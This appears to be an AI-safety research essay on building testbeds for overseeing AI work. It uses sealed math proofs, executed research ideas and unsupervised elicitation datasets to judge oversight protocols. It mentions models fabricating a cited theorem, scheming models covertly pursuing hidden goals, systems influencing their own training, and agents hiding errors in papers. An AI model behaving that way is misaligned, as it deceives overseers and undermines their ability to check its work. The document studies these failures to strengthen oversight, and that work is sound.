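In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had a proof for each, usually of five pages or less, that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, so the seal didn't depend on any cutoff. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the web.

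The mathematicians had tried about 20 questions on Google and OpenAI models, partly to check that no answer already existed. They turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30 days. So the companies held some of the questions before the public did, though the mathematicians tried to keep the answers private.

Grading the answers was harder than keeping them secret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions in the organisers' own trials, but only two were right. OpenAI published ten attempts and at first thought six were probably correct, but its *First Proof submissions* (2026) withdraws that judgement for one, after the mathematicians' commentary and further analysis by others. Google's Aletheia also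 seemed to have solved six, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one. An earlier Scientific American story described most of the public submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

A sealed proof can't be used like an answer key, because a correct conclusion may have many valid proofs. If the question is whether a statement is true, the sealed answer quickly exposes a proof of the wrong conclusion, but somebody has to read each proof of the right one. One of Aletheia's submissions contained a well-hidden fatal error, followed by a second proof that depended on the first. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this submission to test an AI checker, but first had to cut the second proof and spell out an assumption that specialists take for granted.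 Without these changes, the checker could easily have rejected it for the wrong reason.

The organisers also couldn't verify how much human help the systems had received. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that a model retry a promising strategy, as Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out. So for the second batch of questions, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human input after the start.

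In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists graded 39 submissions from four systems. Each submission went to two or three referees under a random animal name that hid which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review.

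By this standard, 17 submissions passed. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems and produced nothing on a seventh because of a technical fault. Such details can make even a mathematical result unclear. Scientific American's summary, for example, gives the best score as "six or seven".

One question was for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set the question could prove the inequality only for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including every *p* of the form 1/*k*, and found counterexamples for most values above one third. The referees passed its submission and judged part of it new. A grader who only compared the submission with the sealed answer would probably have failed it.

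### Turning the proofs into a test of judges

First Proof measures what AI systems can solve, but its submissions would also suit an oversight experiment. Non-mathematicians could judge them using an oversight protocol before the referees' verdicts came out, and those verdicts would then serve as gold labels. The errors are natural, and common enough that a judge who approved everything in the second batch would have been right only 44% of the time.

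The errors also vary in how hard they are to detect. On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper. A judge could have caught this by opening the paper. On another, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker technical condition. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate. At least five of the 22 failed submissions contained a statement that they were incomplete. Organisers would need to remove or separate these, since judges could reject them without following any mathematics.

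Proving a theorem is still a clearly defined task, so these proofs reproduce the effort of checking and the risk of being fooled, but not disagreement about what good work is.

The third batch, in October 2026, added a form of the stopping problem. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, while a system built on an open-weight model solved none.

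A testbed could score judges the same way, with a small penalty for declining to give a verdict and a large one for approving a bad proof. But it couldn't easily measure progress between batches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### When the outcome contradicts the reviewers

Research proposals are less clear-cut than proofs. The labels in TASTE, the set of AI safety proposals, came from researchers who had read the proposals but hadn't seen anyone carry them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how well such opinions hold up once the ideas are carried out. They took ideas for language-model research that experts had already scored blind, 19 written by people and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers.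 The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the ideas, and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. New reviewers then graded the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
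| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had a clear lead over the human ideas before anyone tried them, and lost it afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, but several reviews covered the same project. When the reviews are averaged into one score per idea, the lead isn't significant on any measure.

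Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Those who saw the results could notice that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or hadn't been compared with a strong alternative. Some AI ideas had also impressed the first reviewers because they included evaluations with human participants, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. The researchers made this change to six ideas, and leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusions.

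Blinding kept the source of the ideas from swaying the first reviewers, but they still lacked information that only the experiment would provide. A testbed that used their scores as gold labels would have rewarded judges for preferring the AI ideas.

The later scores are still reviewers' opinions, though better informed ones, rather than pure outcomes. Only one person or team executed each idea, so a good idea could fail through bad luck or weak work. Reviewers rated the faithfulness of the execution and the code quality about the same in both groups, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the difference. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and ideas in other fields may hold up better or worse.

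At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the 43 projects and their reviews would cost roughly $123,000, excluding computing. In fields with longer experiments, outcomes would cost more and take longer, and for some questions, waiting for the answer would be too dangerous.

### Leaks before publication

An answer can be available months before it is formally published. A paper that appears in June may have circulated as a preprint in January, after a talk the previous autumn. Developers may also keep training a model after collecting most of its text, so its training data can include material from after its official cutoff. Organisers should therefore date a result from its first public mention and leave a margin of several months between the model's official cutoff and that date.

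Researchers can test a model's stated training cutoff by blocking its web access and having it forecast results from each month before and after that date. A sudden fall in accuracy suggests that the model remembered the earlier results, although a gradual decline may only mean that newer topics are less familiar. Bowkis and colleagues note that using an older model leaves more finished research to test on.

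An answer can stay secret even when the idea behind it is public. In First Proof's second batch, Richard Schwartz set a variant of a problem about Möbius bands that he had solved in a recent paper. He expected that a good graduate student would solve the variant fairly quickly if they knew that paper, but would need years if they didn't. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof. The organisers had dropped two other candidate problems because the answers followed too easily from existing work. How easily an answer follows from existing work is a matter of degree, so testbed designers should record how close each question is to the published literature.

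### Luck and missing failures

Chance variation in an experiment's result can make a correct judgement look wrong. Suppose a new training method improves a model by one point on average, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of two points. About 31% of single runs will show no improvement, and a judge scored against one of them will be marked wrong for correctly saying that the method helps. Averaging four runs cuts this to 16%. When nobody can repeat the experiment, as with a large clinical trial, judges should give probabilities, and the team needs enough separate questions for chance errors to average out.

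Finished research is also a biased sample. Suppose 100 teams each try an idea, and 30 of the ideas work. If 27 of the successes and 14 of the failures lead to papers, a judge who always predicts success would be right on 66% of the published projects but only 30% of the full set. A protocol that merely made judges more optimistic would therefore look good on the published set.

The remedy is to choose projects before anyone knows how they will end and to follow up on all of them. Si and colleagues came close by assigning ideas at random instead of picking the promising ones, but only 43 of the 66 participants finished. Nearly all of the others left for personal reasons, but one project ended because its idea was too vague, which is evidence about the idea's quality.

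First Proof has a stronger version of this bias, because every question had to have a short human solution. Telling a system to prove a statement reveals that the statement is true and has a proof of a few pages, which a mathematician choosing what to work on wouldn't know. Such collections also exclude questions that experts never settle, which are often the fuzziest ones.

Once the organisers release an answer, they can't seal it again. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on First Proof's third batch with web access switched off. A language model then compared the results with the published answers but didn't review the proofs. The original five systems were tested while the answers were still sealed and were judged by human referees, so their scores aren't comparable with this system's.

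Suitable new questions come slowly. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few a year, and First Proof (2026) plans its next batch for January 2027. A team that needs hundreds of verdicts could have many judges assess each submission, but this would mainly reduce the noise from differences between judges, and ten problems would still be a small sample of mathematics.

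## Does success in such a testbed carry over to tasks nobody can check?

In every design so far, somebody or something eventually grades the work. A statistician reads the trial plan, referees read the proof, or a laboratory publishes the protein's structure. The tasks that most worry oversight researchers may never get a grade, which suggests an argument against relying on testbeds at all:

1. An expert, an outcome or an answer key can score every task in a testbed by the end of the experiment.
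2. On the tasks of greatest concern, nothing can score the work before people have to act on it.
3. Whatever makes those tasks impossible to score may also make oversight protocols fail on them.

If all three premises hold, designers who choose tasks they can score may leave out the property that matters most. A protocol could then pass every testbed and still fail in real use.

The first premise is true by design, because an experiment needs a final score to measure anything. The second may fit future systems better than current ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseers lose access to ground truth once a system is smarter than they are, but that current models haven't really reached that point. For example, First Proof's referees could still grade the AI systems' proofs.

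The third premise is the most doubtful, because whether it holds depends on why nobody can check. Nobody can score a forecast of a paper's results until the paper appears, and then anyone can, but the forecaster's task is the same. A testbed with sealed answers should be a fair test if the only obstacle to checking is time or money, but it may not be if people lack the concepts they need to check.

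Danger is another obstacle. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a body. Griffin suggests that AI capabilities research can get fairly safe and fairly direct feedback, because a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score or a company's profits. The most direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

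When it's too dangerous to find out whether a verdict was right, the verdict can't be scored, but the judge's task may be the same as in a safe case. Reviewers could assess a weak system, where a wrong verdict does no harm, using much the same reasoning as for a powerful one. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave. For example, an advanced system might try to influence its own training. A weak system couldn't do this, so reviewers would get no practice at noticing it.

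### Passing and failing

Failing a testbed can be strong evidence that a protocol won't work on tasks nobody can check, even if passing is only weak evidence that it will. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate protocols would work on such tasks. Of those 30, 27 pass the testbed, but so do 35 of the 70 that wouldn't work. A protocol that passes then has a 44% chance of working (27 of 62), up from 30%, while one that fails has only an 8% chance (3 of 38). A team can therefore use the testbed to discard protocols even if it can't use it to approve them.

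This assumes that a good protocol usually passes, but even a good one can't pass if judges already catch the errors without help, as they did in New York University's code experiments.

Passing several testbeds is stronger evidence than passing one, but how much stronger depends on what the testbeds have in common. If the results of three testbeds were independent, a protocol that passed all three would have a 71% chance of working. But suppose half of the 70 bad protocols fail on uncheckable tasks only because of something that every testbed leaves out. Those 35 would pass the testbeds as often as the good ones, so even a protocol that passed a thousand testbeds would have only a 46% chance of working (30 of 65).

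### Widening the gap in steps

In an appendix to her proposal, Cotra considered the case where models are better than every human at a task, so no expert can check the result. If similar tools had already worked in several domains and for people of several ability levels, without relying on the experts' knowledge, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

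Take an invented experiment in which people judge whether trial plans are sound, and half the plans are. Statisticians are right 95% of the time, and the team tests debate on four groups who know progressively less:

| Judges | Accuracy alone | Expertise gap | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics students | 85% | 10 points | 93% |
| Doctors | 75% | 20 points | 90% |
| Historians | 65% | 30 points | 87% |
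| Teenagers | 55% | 40 points | 84% |

Accuracy falls by three points for each ten-point increase in the gap. Extending the line by one step predicts 81% accuracy at a gap of 50 points. With 200 verdicts per group, this forecast has a standard error of about three points, so the team might reasonably conclude that debate gets worse slowly and predictably.

But the gap can't exceed 45 points unless something misleads people, because people who guess are right half the time. A teenager judging a statistician's plan and a statistician judging a plan far beyond human understanding might both be guessing, and so show the same gap, though debate could probably help the teenager much more.

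The line can also fail because the errors change. In the table, every flaw was one that a statistician could recognise and a debater could explain. Suppose that debate still gives 84% accuracy on plans of this kind, but that a share *s* of a more advanced system's plans turn on an idea no human has. On those, judges go by how convincing the plan sounds and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is then

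accuracy = 0.84(1 − s) + 0.40s

If *s* is a half, accuracy is 62%, almost 20 points below the forecast. If *s* is one, judges do worse than guessing. The four groups provide no information about *s*, because the team could score only plans whose flaws the statisticians recognised. More judges or plans would make the line more precise but would not make the forecast more reliable.

A commenter on Cotra's post argued that it is easy to make people non-experts by limiting their time or withholding some facts, but overseers will eventually face tasks for which people haven't developed the right concepts, or which they couldn't understand even after years of study. A team could get a little closer to studying such tasks by recording how long a statistician needs to explain each flaw to a teenager. If debate works for flaws that take five minutes to explain but fails for those that take five hours,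 the average in the table hides evidence that debate may fail on harder tasks.

Developers might avoid a long extrapolation by using each generation of AI to help assess a slightly more capable successor. But if each assessment had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all ten assessments in a series would be right only about 60% of the time. An early mistake could also affect later assessments, because a wrongly approved system would help to produce them.

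### The owner and the lawyer

The commenter who gave an 80% probability that sandwiching has no general solution without major conceptual progress thought people had been trying to solve it for centuries. For example, a business owner who hires a lawyer knows what a contract is for but can't tell whether its clauses will achieve that, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. The commenter expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would get a much better contract, and had seen the same advantage in product designers who could program.

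Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem so far, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. She agreed that it might need new concepts, but thought attempts to solve it could lead to them. Another reply was that an owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as the expert. It is impractical for a person to study for a year per contract, but many copies of a model might do equivalent work by each handling a small part. People in the thread disagreed about whether many short pieces of thinking can replace one long one.

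The comparison with lawyers is good evidence that asking an expert for help doesn't close the gap. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an overseer can do things with a model that a client can't do with a lawyer, such as erasing its memory and asking again. But clients get some protection from courts and from lawyers' reputations, both of which depend on bad contracts eventually being discovered.

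The commenter also predicted that the most impressive results would come from projects that avoided the hard part of the problem. Cotra expected a real solution to look more impressive than ordinary training on human feedback. Bowman and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because its multiple-choice format and the answers shown to participants removed much of the difficulty.

### When the experts aren't right

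The reader who raised abortion objected that moral disagreement needn't involve a mistake on either side. Doctors mostly share standards for judging medical advice, but moral experts might disagree widely about how much of one's income to give to charity. Cotra thought the important distinction was whether the people evaluating an answer could tell what was going on, rather than whether the question was a moral one.

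Another commenter replied that most human values are too obvious for anyone to call them moral questions. Someone who asks for a fusion power plant probably also wants a design that nobody can easily turn into a bomb. They may not think to say so, but would agree at once if somebody pointed it out. Experts who correct an omission like this help people get what they already want, and sandwiching was meant for such cases.

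Many ordinary tasks mix the two. A surgeon advising someone with chronic back pain knows the chances of relief and of complications, but the patient has to decide how much risk the relief is worth. If the surgeon's recommendation is the gold label, a protocol can score well by making patients as willing to take risks as the surgeon is. Designers could show judges the expert's reasons after the experiment. Where judges accept that they made a mistake, the label can stand. Where they understand the reasons and still disagree, the team should probably drop the item or score only its factual part. (Some judges will give in to an expert without being persuaded, so this check isn't perfect either.)

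### Errors that a testbed may leave out

Bowkis and colleagues describe three features of AI-generated research that would make its errors harder to catch. Pieces of evidence may share hidden flaws, mistakes may look different from human ones, and training may select for work that reviewers approve of.

They give the example of ten papers that each find that a new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20%, and each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming but would also clear a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study clears the model whether or not it is scheming,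 the chance is about 1 in 40. A reviewer who treated the studies as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 100, even if every paper were honest and competent.

Debate doesn't solve this as it stands, because the judge checks one disputed step in a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the reviewer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Researchers can at least measure how well agents combine such probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this by testing how well they predict sets of related events.

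A research agent might, for example, make the unhuman mistake of saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. People who plant errors probably won't think of such mistakes either. If a testbed uses a model's natural errors instead of planted ones, the final scorer may miss the strange ones, and the protocol would then get credit for accepting bad work.

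A testbed with a fixed assistant, such as Bowman and colleagues', doesn't test what happens when assistants are selected for winning approval. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. This would show which errors escape which kinds of review.

### How science manages without an answer key

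People have discovered many truths that nobody could check at first, which is perhaps the best reason for optimism about oversight. Scientific institutions often reward correct ideas even when no answer is known in advance. Experiments settle some questions directly. Investors can fund a promising idea years before anyone knows whether it works, because they expect to profit if it does. Many scientists spend years on a problem because they want to know the answer, then share what they find. If researchers understood why this works, they might be able to train models in a similar way.

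Peer review is a less encouraging example, because it rewards papers that convince reviewers. In several fields, reviewers have approved many findings that other researchers later failed to reproduce. Bowkis and colleagues note that science corrects itself well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

Most scientific successes were eventually checked in some way, and even an investor's reward depends on a later outcome. The history of science is therefore better evidence for using sealed answers in testbeds than for confidence about questions that never get an answer. Philosophy would be a closer comparison, but its progress is hard to judge because nobody can check the answers, which also makes a model's philosophy hard to score.

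### Making tidy data less tidy

Researchers can't test a protocol on tasks that nobody can score, but they can take tasks that are easy to score and add difficulties that real work is likely to have. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods meant to get true answers from a model without human judgement of hard questions. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels, while easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels for easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones.

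Both approaches had done well on standard datasets, but Canavan and colleagues thought these datasets were too clean. Truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the examples, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

They tested the methods on two Llama 3.1 models, which are old by now, and had them judge statements without writing out any reasoning. Some methods used prompts, including one in which the model labelled its own examples over several rounds. Others used a linear probe, which scores a statement by measuring the model's internal activity along a chosen direction. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised technique, looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to a claim marked true and the same claim marked false. Another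 unsupervised technique picks the direction along which such pairs vary most. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tried combining the two approaches, and pooling a hundred or more probes.

In the first set of tests, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school maths problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's processing.

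The methods had similar trouble with features that occur naturally in text. When the question was whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except one type of pooled probe gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The pooled probes that did well on the political statements were not similarly successful here.

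The imbalance tests included a security task, in which the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. A change of model can be enough to make a method fail. Anthropic hoped for a gain on a production model, but the result was too small to distinguish from chance.

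Some difficulties didn't affect the probes as expected. On the maths problems, the researchers had reason to expect two of the unsupervised probes to fail if all the training solutions were wrong, but these probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. They did much worse when all the solutions were right. So designers can't just guess which difficulties will matter.

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods judged the maths well, but all were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's March 2026 summary, explains two of the failures. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics, and the method in which the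 model labelled its own examples marked every liberal answer correct.

Combining approaches or pooling probes sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three challenges. Performance on tasks without labels might be even worse, because the researchers used true labels to choose which layer of the model to probe and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and they acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic.

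A team that had tested these methods only on the clean datasets would have seen good scores and had no reason to suspect a problem. On unlabelled political statements, a method that mistook political leaning for truth could still answer confidently, and its output would not reveal the mistake. Canavan and colleagues caught this mistake because they still had the labels, and they warn that real tasks may contain difficulties that their datasets lack.
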